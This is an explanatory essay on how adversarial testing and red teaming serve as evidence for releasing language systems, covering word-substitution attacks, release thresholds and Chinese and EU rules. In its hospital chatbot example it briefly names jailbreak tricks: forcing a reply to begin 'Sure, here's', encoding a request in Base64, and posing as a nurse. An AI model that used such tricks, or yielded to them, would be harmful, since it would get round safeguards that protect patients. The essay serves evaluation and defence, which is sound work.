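# Adversarial testing as evidence for deploying language systems

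## What adversarial testing is and what a release decision asks of it

Adversarial testing means giving a system inputs chosen to make it fail. In language processing, the system may be a classifier that sorts film reviews, a chatbot, or an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools). Researchers began using adversarial testing to find out what their models had failed to learn. Developers, buyers and regulators now also use the results to decide whether a system may be deployed, which is harder to determine from a test.

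Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to release a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. The supplier has tested it with 520 hostile prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests) and reports that it failed on none of them. Strictly, the hospital can conclude only that this version of the chatbot, with these settings, gave those prompts no answer that the supplier's scoring counted as harmful. If the prompts behave like independent draws from some larger pool, the hospital can also be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on no more than 0.57% of that pool, as Kaur calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). But the pool consists of prompts like those on the list. Patients will write about their own prescriptions in their own words, and occasionally someone will try persistently to get a dangerous answer. The hospital still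 doesn't know how often the chatbot will fail in either case.

### The basic terms

Most evaluation of language models has relied on held-out accuracy. Researchers set aside part of a dataset, develop the model on the rest, and measure how often it is right on the part they set aside. The result describes performance on inputs of the same kind as the model learned from. In an adversarial test, as Potts explained in the Stanford lecture *Adversarial testing* (2020), testers write a new set of examples that they suspect or know will be hard for the system. The score will usually be worse, and it doesn't estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the testers didn't choose the examples to resemble ordinary use.

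Red teaming is adversarial testing by people or programs that search for failures and usually adjust to what they see. The US standards institute has a broader definition: NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry, reads "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A fixed list of prompts would pass under that wording, and many authors do call it red teaming. The looseness starts to matter once a rule demands red teaming. CSET, in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, warns that such a rule will be wide open to interpretation unless regulators settle on a common definition, and that red teaming is in any case a single phase of a broader process. (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

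To interpret any result, a reader also needs to know its threat model and its judge. The threat model describes who might cause the failure, what they want, and what access, skill and number of attempts they have. The judge is the person, rule or model used to decide whether an output counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a failure, according to the judge.

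An attack on a text classifier shows how these fit together. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked several models, including BERT, a Google language model that they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Their program, TextFooler, deletes each word of a review in turn to see which deletions most reduce the classifier's confidence in the right label. Starting with the most influential word, it then substitutes near-synonyms of the same part of speech that keep the sentence similar in meaning by an automatic measure, and it stops when the label flips. In one example, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the label. On long IMDB reviews, changing about 6% of the words reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, an attack success rate of roughly 85% on the reviews it had first labelled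 correctly. The threat model is an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier but can query it freely and read its confidence scores. Free querying matters because the attack needed over 1,100 queries per review on average.

Judging whether these attacks succeed depends partly on the assumption that the correct label stays the same because the meaning does. Jin and colleagues checked this with human raters, who scored a sample of altered short reviews at 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. But Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, had people rate individual substitutions from four word-substitution attack methods on BERT, and concluded from the ratings that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Both findings may hold, since a clumsy synonym can distort a sentence and still leave a negative review negative. However, a success rate is close to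 useless without a description of how success was judged, because that choice can change the result this much.

Attacks on a chatbot usually take the form of a jailbreak, a change to a harmful request, or to the system's settings, that gets the chatbot to comply. A tester might ask the hospital's chatbot how to alter a prescription and, if refused, try again with an added instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or with the whole request in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists both tricks and points out that the judge, often another language model, only stands in for the standard people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether the answer breaks a policy. The hospital can choose from several threat models, such as a confused patient, a teenager with a list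 of jailbreaks from a forum, or a determined attacker with software that tries thousands of variants. Testing with a fixed list of 520 prompts covers, at best, the kind of attack the teenager would make.

### From diagnosing models to approving releases

Much of the early work tested systems that nobody would deploy now, but its methods are still used. In 2017 the standard test of reading comprehension was SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The best system scored 84.7% on F1, a measure of overlap between the given answer and the right one, and people scored 91.2%. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that the systems understood much of what they read. Their attack added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. To write it, a program changed the names, numbers and adjectives in the question,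 made up a false answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gave the correct answer, John Elway, but the added sentence mentioned a Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system answered Jeff Dean.

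They also gave the idea a definition that still serves. Let v(x, f) be the score of model f on example x, and let A be an adversary that turns x into a new example, perhaps after querying f. Then

- standard accuracy is the average of v(x, f) over the test set;
- adversarial accuracy is the average of v(A(x, f), f) over the same set.

The score on altered examples is meaningful only if a person would still give the listed answer and the alteration is small. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4% under an attack that tried up to five sentences per question and used the one that lowered the score most. When a single sentence was picked at random instead, human readers' scores fell by only 3.4 points.

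TextFooler and similar attacks on classifiers followed within a few years. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a plainer approach drawn from software engineering. It organizes tests in a grid of linguistic abilities, such as negation, and test types. Some tests are simple cases with a known answer. Others change an input in a way that should leave the output the same, such as naming a different city in a complaint about an airline, or should shift it in a known direction. Testers generate hundreds of cases from templates. Commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed nearly every time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The testers aimed these sentences at suspected weaknesses, though they are hardly attacks, since any customer might write them.

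Newer models did better on these tests but did not pass them. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) retested over 20 models, all small by the standards of 2026. The best score against Jia and Liang's added sentences was 84.1%, 9.7 points below the same model's ordinary score. Models that identified duplicate questions with at least 89% accuracy on the usual test set reached 95% on fewer than half of the CheckList tests. Gupta and colleagues also found that researchers had exaggerated the success of attacks such as TextFooler, which fits Hauser and colleagues' findings.

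This earlier work was diagnostic, but Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) moved towards using attacks to decide whether to approve a system. In *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, they complained that people in the field still took "testing" to mean measuring held-out accuracy, and they proposed turning attacks into tests to run before release. Each test would vary the input along one dimension, such as spelling or grammar, and the system would have to stay above a threshold that experts and representatives of the people affected had agreed on.

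With chatbots, the typical failure then became a harmful answer rather than a wrong label, and jailbreaks became the usual attack. With agents, the hostile text can come from sources other than the user. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) describes prompt injection, in which untrusted content, such as a retrieved document, enters the agent's context and conflicts with the instructions it ought to follow. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative information about weaknesses but increasingly produces numbers, which are easy to turn into thresholds and rankings.

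Governments took an interest at about the same time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the next administration revoked, called for guidelines on red teaming. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records the order's definition of the term. Since August 2025, *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The Act still describes testing as a way to find problems. In practice, Kaur observes, every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations as evidence that a model is safe enough before deploying it, and regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight.

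### Diagnosing, comparing and certifying

People now use the same kind of adversarial test for at least three purposes, each requiring different evidence: finding flaws to fix, comparing two systems, and certifying one system for release.

One failure is enough for diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial classifiers, a mature product that the team already tested heavily. The team thought up roughly 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs that it had not known about and planned to fix. It did not need to know how often customers wrote sentences like the ones that failed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly describes the goal of red teaming as improving a product, and adds that an organisation need not address every risk its testers identify.

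To compare two systems, testers must also give both the same test, and the test must bear on the quality in dispute. Potts ranked the sixteen reading systems before and after Jia and Liang's attack. The system in first place dropped to joint fifth, and the one in seventh rose to first. Which of the two is better depends on what a buyer wants it for. Comparing attack success rates from separate studies is even riskier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The conclusion would be worthless even if the arithmetic were correct. Red-teaming studies can differ in the same way, for example in how many tries they allow per request or who judges the answers.

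Certification is a claim about how one particular system will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. When the commercial classifiers they tested passed some simple fairness checks, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that this does not mean the classifiers are fair, "just that they are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly cautions that finding no risks through red teaming does not imply that the risks are low, and that results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model.

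Security engineers have faced this problem for longer. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, evaluators carry out a vulnerability analysis. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, the analysis may assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, while buyers tend to picture skilled attackers working for weeks. The certificate also doesn't cover weaknesses discovered afterwards. The study attributes these failures to a mismatch: "discovery is open-ended, evaluation is bounded." A chatbot's test report has the same limits, and a prompt that works against the chatbot may circulate the week after release.

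Suppose that in an earlier round the hospital's chatbot gave a dangerous dose in response to a prompt whose writer posed as a nurse. The supplier then changed the chatbot's instructions, reran the 520 prompts and got the clean result. This is good evidence for the supplier's engineers that the repair works on the prompts that used to cause trouble, but it is weak evidence for the hospital's release decision because the supplier already knew about those prompts. A bad result can also be weak evidence for a release decision. The drop to 36.4% showed researchers that reading systems were matching words, but a buyer could not use it to estimate how often those systems erred on ordinary paragraphs, few of which end with a decoy.

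Comparing two models can take more prompts than certifying one. Kaur notes that when the true harm rate is around 1%, a list of 520 prompts can be long enough to put a useful limit on one model's rate but far too short to show that a new model has halved it. Even a sound limit leaves a decision to make. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* argues that a red-team report is not the same as readiness, because somebody must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the organisation can enforce that decision.

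### What must hold between the test and real use

Kaur sets out three conditions for inferring how a system will behave in use from how it performs on a test. The test must have enough trials to tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Its inputs must relate to those the system will receive in use. The system's good behaviour must also extend beyond the exact test inputs, so that a pass reflects some lasting property of the system rather than practice on the test.

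More trials cannot make up for unsuitable inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested ways to predict whether various kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. For kinds whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, tests using prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of past conversations with the new model predicted it correctly 92% of the time. The researchers still consider difficult prompts crucial for finding rare and severe failures, which a sample of ordinary conversations may not contain.

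Jia and Liang's attempt to repair one of their reading systems shows why robustness needs to extend beyond the tested inputs. They retrained the system on paragraphs with added sentences like those in the attack, and its score under attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. Then they changed the set of false answers and moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning. On this changed attack, the retrained system scored 39.2% and the original scored 34.3%. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. Similarly, a supplier that had tuned its chatbot on the 520 prompts could report the same clean result to the hospital even if the chatbot still failed on other prompts.

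## Setting the requirement and the pass mark before testing

The supplier chose the 520 prompts, the scoring and, in effect, the standard that the chatbot had to meet, because the hospital had not written down its own. Testing can answer a question only if the question specifies the system, its users, the harm, the threat model, the metric and the pass mark, so "Is it safe to release?" is too broad. The pass mark is the result, fixed before testing, that the system must reach to be released.

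The test should cover the whole system that patients will use. In the hospital's case, that means the language model, the hospital's instructions, the leaflets the model searches and any filter on its answers. Testing the model alone can overstate the danger, because a filter may catch a dangerous answer, or understate it, because an outdated leaflet may cause one. Tan and colleagues similarly left raw language models out of their proposal because it is unclear how to evaluate a model that has no particular task. They expected certifiers to approve finished products, such as a system that answers customers' enquiries, rather than the general-purpose model underneath.

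The description of the harm has to be precise enough for two judges to apply it the same way. "Dangerous medical advice" is too loose, but a pharmacist could consistently apply "a dose above the licensed maximum, or a failure to send someone with signs of an overdose to emergency care".

The choice of metric matters just as much. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that supposedly detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every question would do perfectly on a test that counted only harmful answers. The hospital therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of ordinary questions that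 get a useful reply.

The pass mark should be set before testing because people find it easy to excuse a result they have already seen. Three failures in 520 will look tolerable to a manager who has announced a launch date. The right pass mark depends on how serious a failure would be, and so does the amount of evidence the hospital should demand.

### The six steps of DOCTOR

Tan and colleagues set out a procedure for turning worries about a system into tests with thresholds. They called it DOCTOR, after the first letters of its six steps.

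1. *Define reliability requirements.* Experts and advocates for the people affected agree on the dimensions to test, the metrics, and an acceptable threshold for each dimension. A dimension is one way in which real inputs vary, such as spelling. "Gender" is too vague to test, but "gender pronouns" will do, because testers can change the pronouns and see what happens.
2. *Operationalize dimensions as distributions.* Language specialists turn each dimension into something from which a program can draw altered examples, such as a set of rules for misspelling words.
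3. *Construct tests.* The tests should preferably not need access to the model's internal parameters, so that people outside the development team can write them.
4. *Test the system and report results.* The scores for each dimension go on the model card, a published summary of a model's properties and intended use. Testers can keep the altered examples for auditors.
5. *Observe the deployed system's behaviour.* The operator asks the people affected what is going wrong, through panels called community juries or, in a small organisation, an online form.
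6. *Refine the requirements and tests.* The operator adds dimensions and changes priorities and thresholds in response.

Most of the difficult decisions come in the first step, before anyone writes a test. Tan and colleagues suggest asking who will use the system, which varieties of language they use, how those varieties differ from the training data, and what happens to the least represented users if the system serves them worse. They add that the answers may help people decide whether the system should exist.

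### Average-case and worst-case tests

Tan and colleagues wrote one algorithm for both average-case and worst-case tests. It starts with a set of source texts and the desired output for each. For each source text, it draws a batch of altered versions that differ along the chosen dimension. The system processes each version, and a scoring function compares its output with the desired one. An average-case test keeps the mean score of the batch, while a worst-case test keeps the lowest score and the version that caused it. Both tests then average the scores they kept over all the source texts.

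In symbols, let X be the set of source texts, C(x) the altered versions of text x, M the system, y′ the desired output for x, and S the scoring function. Then

- average-case score = mean over x in X of [ mean over c in C(x) of S(y′, M(c)) ];
- worst-case score = mean over x in X of [ minimum over c in C(x) of S(y′, M(c)) ].

The worst-case score is a form of Jia and Liang's adversarial accuracy in which the adversary may vary only one thing. Without that restriction, the algorithm becomes a general adversarial attack.

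The restriction makes the result interpretable. If an attack changes spelling, vocabulary and word order at once and the system's score halves, the developers cannot tell which change caused the drop, and the altered text may be something nobody would write. If the attack changes only spelling, and only in ways that real people misspell, the score shows how badly the system can perform for people who misspell. Somebody can then set a threshold for that score, and the developers know what to repair.

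Tan and colleagues call the worst-case score a valid lower bound on performance for the dimension. That is true only if the altered versions are realistic and the search is thorough. A program that draws ten versions from thousands of possible ones finds the worst of the ten, but the real worst case may be lower. Unrealistic versions, on the other hand, make the system look worse than it is. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, and doubt that anyone could guarantee in practice that every sentence generated to imitate African American English is one its speakers might write.

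An average-case test also requires testers to know how often each variation occurs in real use, and many organisations lack such data before release. For a worst-case test, they only need to know which variations are possible.

### An essay grader and non-standard grammar

To illustrate the first step, Tan and colleagues imagine that Singapore's education ministry sets reliability requirements for software that grades students' answers. Schools there teach in English, except in language classes, but many students do not speak English at home, and fluency in the prestigious variety of English is associated with higher social and economic status. A grader that marks down non-standard grammar in a history answer would therefore penalise poorer students for something the examination is not supposed to measure. Researchers have found that automated scorers gave some groups of test-takers, including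 African American men, lower marks than human graders did on one American graduate admissions essay.

Suppose the ministry collects 200 history answers that teachers have marked out of ten. A program makes ten versions of each answer by changing only verb endings and agreement, so "the British surrendered in 1942" may become "the British surrender in 1942". The facts stay the same, so the software should still give the teacher's mark. A version scores 1 if the software's mark is within one point of the teacher's, and 0 otherwise.

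Suppose the teacher gave one answer an 8, and the software gives 8 to six of its versions, 7 to three and 5 to the last. The average-case score for this answer is 0.9 and the worst-case score is 0. Suppose also that over all 200 answers the average-case score is 88% and the worst-case score is 61%. The 61% means that for 78 of the 200 answers, at least one of the ten versions with wrong verbs got a mark more than a point away from the teacher's. With only the average-case score, the ministry might have thought that grammar hardly affected the marks.

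Tan and colleagues recommend stating the worst-case threshold as a relative difference between the two scores. Here it is (88 − 61) / 88, or about 31%. If the ministry had set a limit of 10%, the software would fail. The ministry also needs a minimum for the average, because software that scored 50% on average and 48% at worst would pass easily while marking half the answers wrongly. It must also set the number of versions, because the lowest of a hundred scores will usually be lower than the lowest of ten.

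The same alterations need a different requirement when the examination tests grammar. The software should lower the mark for verb endings that are wrong in the variety of English the student is expected to use, but should still ignore spelling errors. Being "robust to grammatical errors", which is desirable in a grader for history examinations, would be a defect here.

### Unusual writers and hostile ones

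Students who leave off verb endings are writing as they usually do, not attacking the software, and they do not rewrite their answers after seeing how it responds. Someone who fills an answer with impressive keywords is trying to fool the grader. This changes the requirement, because the software should now treat the altered text differently from a proper answer. Tan and colleagues' list of possible test dimensions separates malicious attacks, including TextFooler, from linguistic variation and from attributes such as age or disability. They suggest that linguists choose the most important kinds of linguistic variation and that technical specialists choose the attacks.

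The hospital needs both kinds of requirement. The table shows how they might look, with invented numbers.

| | Patients who write unusually | People seeking a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Misspellings, dialect, literal translations from another language | Anything that works, including text no patient would write |
| Attempts | One or two, not adjusted to the chatbot | Up to 200 messages, revised after each refusal |
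| Required behaviour | The same advice as a patient writing standard English would get | No dangerous answer |
| Metric | Average-case and worst-case scores for each dimension | Share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once |
| Pass mark | Worst case at most 10% below the average, and an average of at least 95% | No success on any of the 50 gravest requests |

An unnatural test input is a flaw when the test is meant to represent patients, but not when it is meant to represent attackers, because a string of gibberish that extracts a dangerous dose is as harmful as a well-written request. Hauser and colleagues' finding that word-substitution attacks rarely preserve meaning is therefore a strong reason not to use those attacks to represent ordinary writers. It is a weaker reason not to use them to test whether an attacker can succeed.

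A repair for one group can hurt the other. The supplier might block messages with many unrecognised words, which would stop hostile requests written in Base64 but also turn away a patient with dyslexia. Tan and colleagues describe a similar conflict in software that looks for violent threats on social media. Earlier systems had flagged posts in African American English as toxic more often than other posts, and a false alarm might send the police to someone's home. If the hospital sets a pass mark only for hostile requests, the supplier will be tempted to meet it with repairs that hurt patients.

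### Who should set the thresholds

Engineers can measure how much worse the essay grader treats non-standard grammar, but they cannot use the measurement alone to decide how much worse is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call such choices "techno-normative", meaning that a value judgement is built into a technical setting. Tan and colleagues propose that ethicists set the thresholds for worst-case performance in consultation with other experts and the people affected. In the Singapore example, the experts are teachers, linguists and computer scientists, and student unions or focus groups represent the students. Tan and colleagues call the choice of which dimensions to test first "a question of values and power".

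Tan and colleagues concede that this much consultation will not be feasible for every system, so they propose dividing the work. A regulator sets minimum standards for a whole industry, a company may set stricter ones to protect its reputation, and a development team runs its own tests to find faults. The regulator should keep its tests hidden from developers so that others can trust the results and developers do not tune their systems to the tests.

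The hospital could use this arrangement on a small scale. Its pharmacists and patient representatives would choose which harms to test for and set the thresholds, and somebody other than the supplier would hold the final test set. The hospital should consult the supplier about what is technically possible, but the supplier has an interest in a low pass mark.

### China's numerical pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets a numerical pass mark for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to contain none of 31 types of risk, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property, and endangering someone's physical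 or mental health. Two of the 31 types, grossly inaccurate answers and answers that are of no help to the user, apply only to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

An appendix describes how to test for this. The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every risk type, medium and language the service supports, and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 political and discriminatory risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. People then mark the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and keyword searches or classifiers mark the answers to another random draw of at least 1,000. The model must score at least 90% by both methods.

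To catch a model that refuses everything, the appendix calls for two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health. The tester draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

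The 90% mark is less strict than it looks. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, and the score pools all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 contains the minimum of 20 questions on endangering someone's health, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model could fail all ten and still score 99% overall, which would make the pass useless to the hospital. A further problem is what a score of 90% implies statistically about answers to other questions.

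The standard is less binding than its wording suggests. The letter T marks it as a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one. The 90% mark is in the main text, but the figures for question banks, sample sizes and refusals are in an appendix headed "for reference". On refusals, the main text sets only a general duty to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Even so, the Standardization Administration of China intends the standard to support the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so providers of those services have a strong reason to meet it. CSET's researchers, who published an English translation in 2026, are unsure how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in the Chinese industry.

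### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act makes adversarial testing a binding duty for some models but sets no numerical pass mark. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and that evaluation must include the documented adversarial testing described earlier. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that providers should do this in particular before a model first goes on the market, and may use internal or independent testers.

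A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the part on safety and security. CSET described the safety and security part as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them.

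Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each provider writes its own acceptance criteria. For every systemic risk it identifies, the provider normally defines measurable tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin for things that could make the assessment too optimistic, such as testers failing to bring out the model's full abilities. If the provider judges a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

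The chapter also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and to give the model the tools and surrounding software it is likely to have in use. They must test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The drafters consider 20 working days an appropriate time for an evaluation for most risks and methods. A separate passage on protecting models against theft shows how specific a threat model can be. One adversary is roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who start with no access to the company.

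None of this would answer the hospital's question. The four risks every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. A provider could test all of them thoroughly without checking whether a chatbot built on its model gives patients the wrong dose.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a preference for technical discussions with providers, with formal powers used when discussions are not sufficient. The Office still sent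 its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

### Fixed numbers or reasoned argument

One advantage of a fixed pass mark is that everyone knows it before the test. A supplier cannot claim that its product is a special case, and an inspector only has to compare two numbers. Tan and colleagues made a related point about the vague wording of proposed AI laws. They noted that companies were choosing whichever definitions of fairness they found most reasonable, "or perhaps easiest to implement", and argued that regulators would have to be more specific for compliance to mean anything.

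But how hard it is to reach a given percentage depends on the questions. Two Chinese providers that build their own question banks can both report 90% on tests of very different difficulty, and a provider that searches harder for its model's weaknesses will tend to score worse. Providers can also raise their scores through one of the safety measures the standard lists, which is to build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, use it to improve the model, and then test again. A provider that also used those questions in its final assessment would be measuring how well the model had learned the test, as Jia and Liang did when they reused their attack on a retrained system.

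For the most serious risks, a percentage may be the wrong kind of requirement. Nobody would release a model because it withheld useful help with a biological weapon 90% of the time. The decision depends on what the model adds to what people can already do, who might misuse it, and whether other safeguards would stop them, and these differ from model to model. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published four months before the final version, was the first draft to leave out key performance indicators. It told readers not to expect any in the final version either and said that the reporting commitments had been strengthened instead.

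The weakness of this approach is that the company that wants to release the model also writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and argues that the model has met the criteria. A regulator who disagrees has to show that a long justification is unsound, which is harder than showing that a score of 88 is below a pass mark of 90. The code provides some protection, since providers must normally bring in independent evaluators and must divide responsibility for risk internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the roles as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, so the manager who owns a risk need not be the one who checks it.

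Timing is a weaker protection because a provider has until two weeks before release to confirm the document containing its criteria, and by then it may have months of test results. It could move a tier in light of those results, but it would have to record the change and the reason for it, and give the AI Office the new version within five working days.

Developers can set exact thresholds even under flexible rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample of the document that the code requires, called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In it, a model reaches one cyberattack tier when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, succeeding half the time. METR offers this as an illustration, not a recommendation. The developer must have stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches the tier, but the model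 hasn't failed. An outsider could check whether a model had reached the tier, but couldn't do so if the developer had only promised to watch for "dangerous cyber capabilities".

European law on high-risk systems, which include many used in education, combines the two approaches. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. The law requires the thresholds to be set in advance but leaves their values open. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards now in preparation to leave the hard choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that review them. An amendment has delayed the rules until 2 December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A school that buys an essay grader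 before then will itself have to ask for the threshold.

For harms that are common enough to count, the best of these arrangements seems to be choosing the pass mark case by case and fixing it before the test. The pass mark can then suit the use, and nobody can change it after seeing the results, which is the easiest way to manipulate the outcome. The hospital could do this for errors that affect ordinary patients. For determined attackers, a single percentage would be of little use, and the hospital would do better to require a written argument from the supplier. But it should state beforehand which findings would stop the release, such as any method of obtaining a lethal dose that a teenager could copy from a forum.

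## Choosing test cases and reusing those made for research

Once the hospital has set its pass marks, it needs inputs to test the chatbot on. It can ask experts to write them, pay people to attack the chatbot, alter existing texts with a program, have another language model generate prompts, or collect messages from real use. It can also reuse a list that researchers have published, as the supplier did with AdvBench. Reusing a list is quick, but researchers choose inputs to answer their own questions, which may differ from the hospital's.

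### Five sources of test inputs

Writing tests by hand gives the most control over what each one measures. In a contrast set, for instance, an expert makes small changes to an existing example so that the right answer changes, and the system succeeds only if it gets every version right. A pharmacist might pair "Can I take paracetamol with ibuprofen?" with "Can I take warfarin with ibuprofen?", since the first combination is usually safe and the second can cause serious bleeding. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an expert can make a contrast set of 1,000 examples in about a week. However, experts only write tests for failures they can imagine.

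People who attack a system can find failures that its designers did not imagine. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse adversarial datasets for language models. One had run competitions to jailbreak models, one of which produced more than 2 million chats. Another had held sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque. Organisers have to recruit the attackers and judge the models' answers, and 2 million chats are too many for people to read. The results also depend on who takes part. The organiser of the competitions conceded that no collection of attacks is representative, because people keep inventing new ones.

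A perturbation program such as TextFooler can alter thousands of texts without human help. However, it produces only inputs close to the original texts, and it may change a text's meaning without detecting the change.

A language model can write prompts on any topic with little effort. One interviewee gives a model a list of risk categories and asks for prompts on each. The results cover more topics than human writers manage, but he adds human-written prompts because he finds them subtler. Any risk missing from the list will probably be missing from the test. Several interviewees also warned that the prompts in a large set may differ by only a few words.

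Only logs of real use contain what users write. To find attacks in logged conversations, one interviewee kept the prompts that one moderation program flagged and whose answers another program classed as harmful. The dataset therefore left out any attack that either program missed. A new product has no logs, and the hospital would have to protect patients' privacy before using messages sent to an existing service.

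Testers can combine these sources. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that WildJailbreak, a public dataset, starts with plainly harmful requests and disguises each one with two to seven tactics that people have used on real chatbots. The hospital could base its tests of ordinary use on questions to its telephone advice line and hire attackers for the hostile tests. Its pharmacists could then add dangerous cases too rare to turn up in either.

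### When test inputs must read naturally

Critics of automatic perturbation argue that it often produces nonsense or changes the meaning of the input. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge short film and business reviews, some original and some altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Participants chose a different label from the listed one for 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points. They thought a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the originals.

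The TextFooler results suggest that the findings of Jin and colleagues and of Hauser and colleagues can both be true. Participants gave the listed label to 86% of the reviews TextFooler altered, close to the 89% for originals, but they suspected a computer had altered 62% of the TextFooler reviews. Two other attacks changed the apparent label far more often. Participants gave the listed label to only 55% of the reviews altered by those attacks, and guessing would have given 50%.

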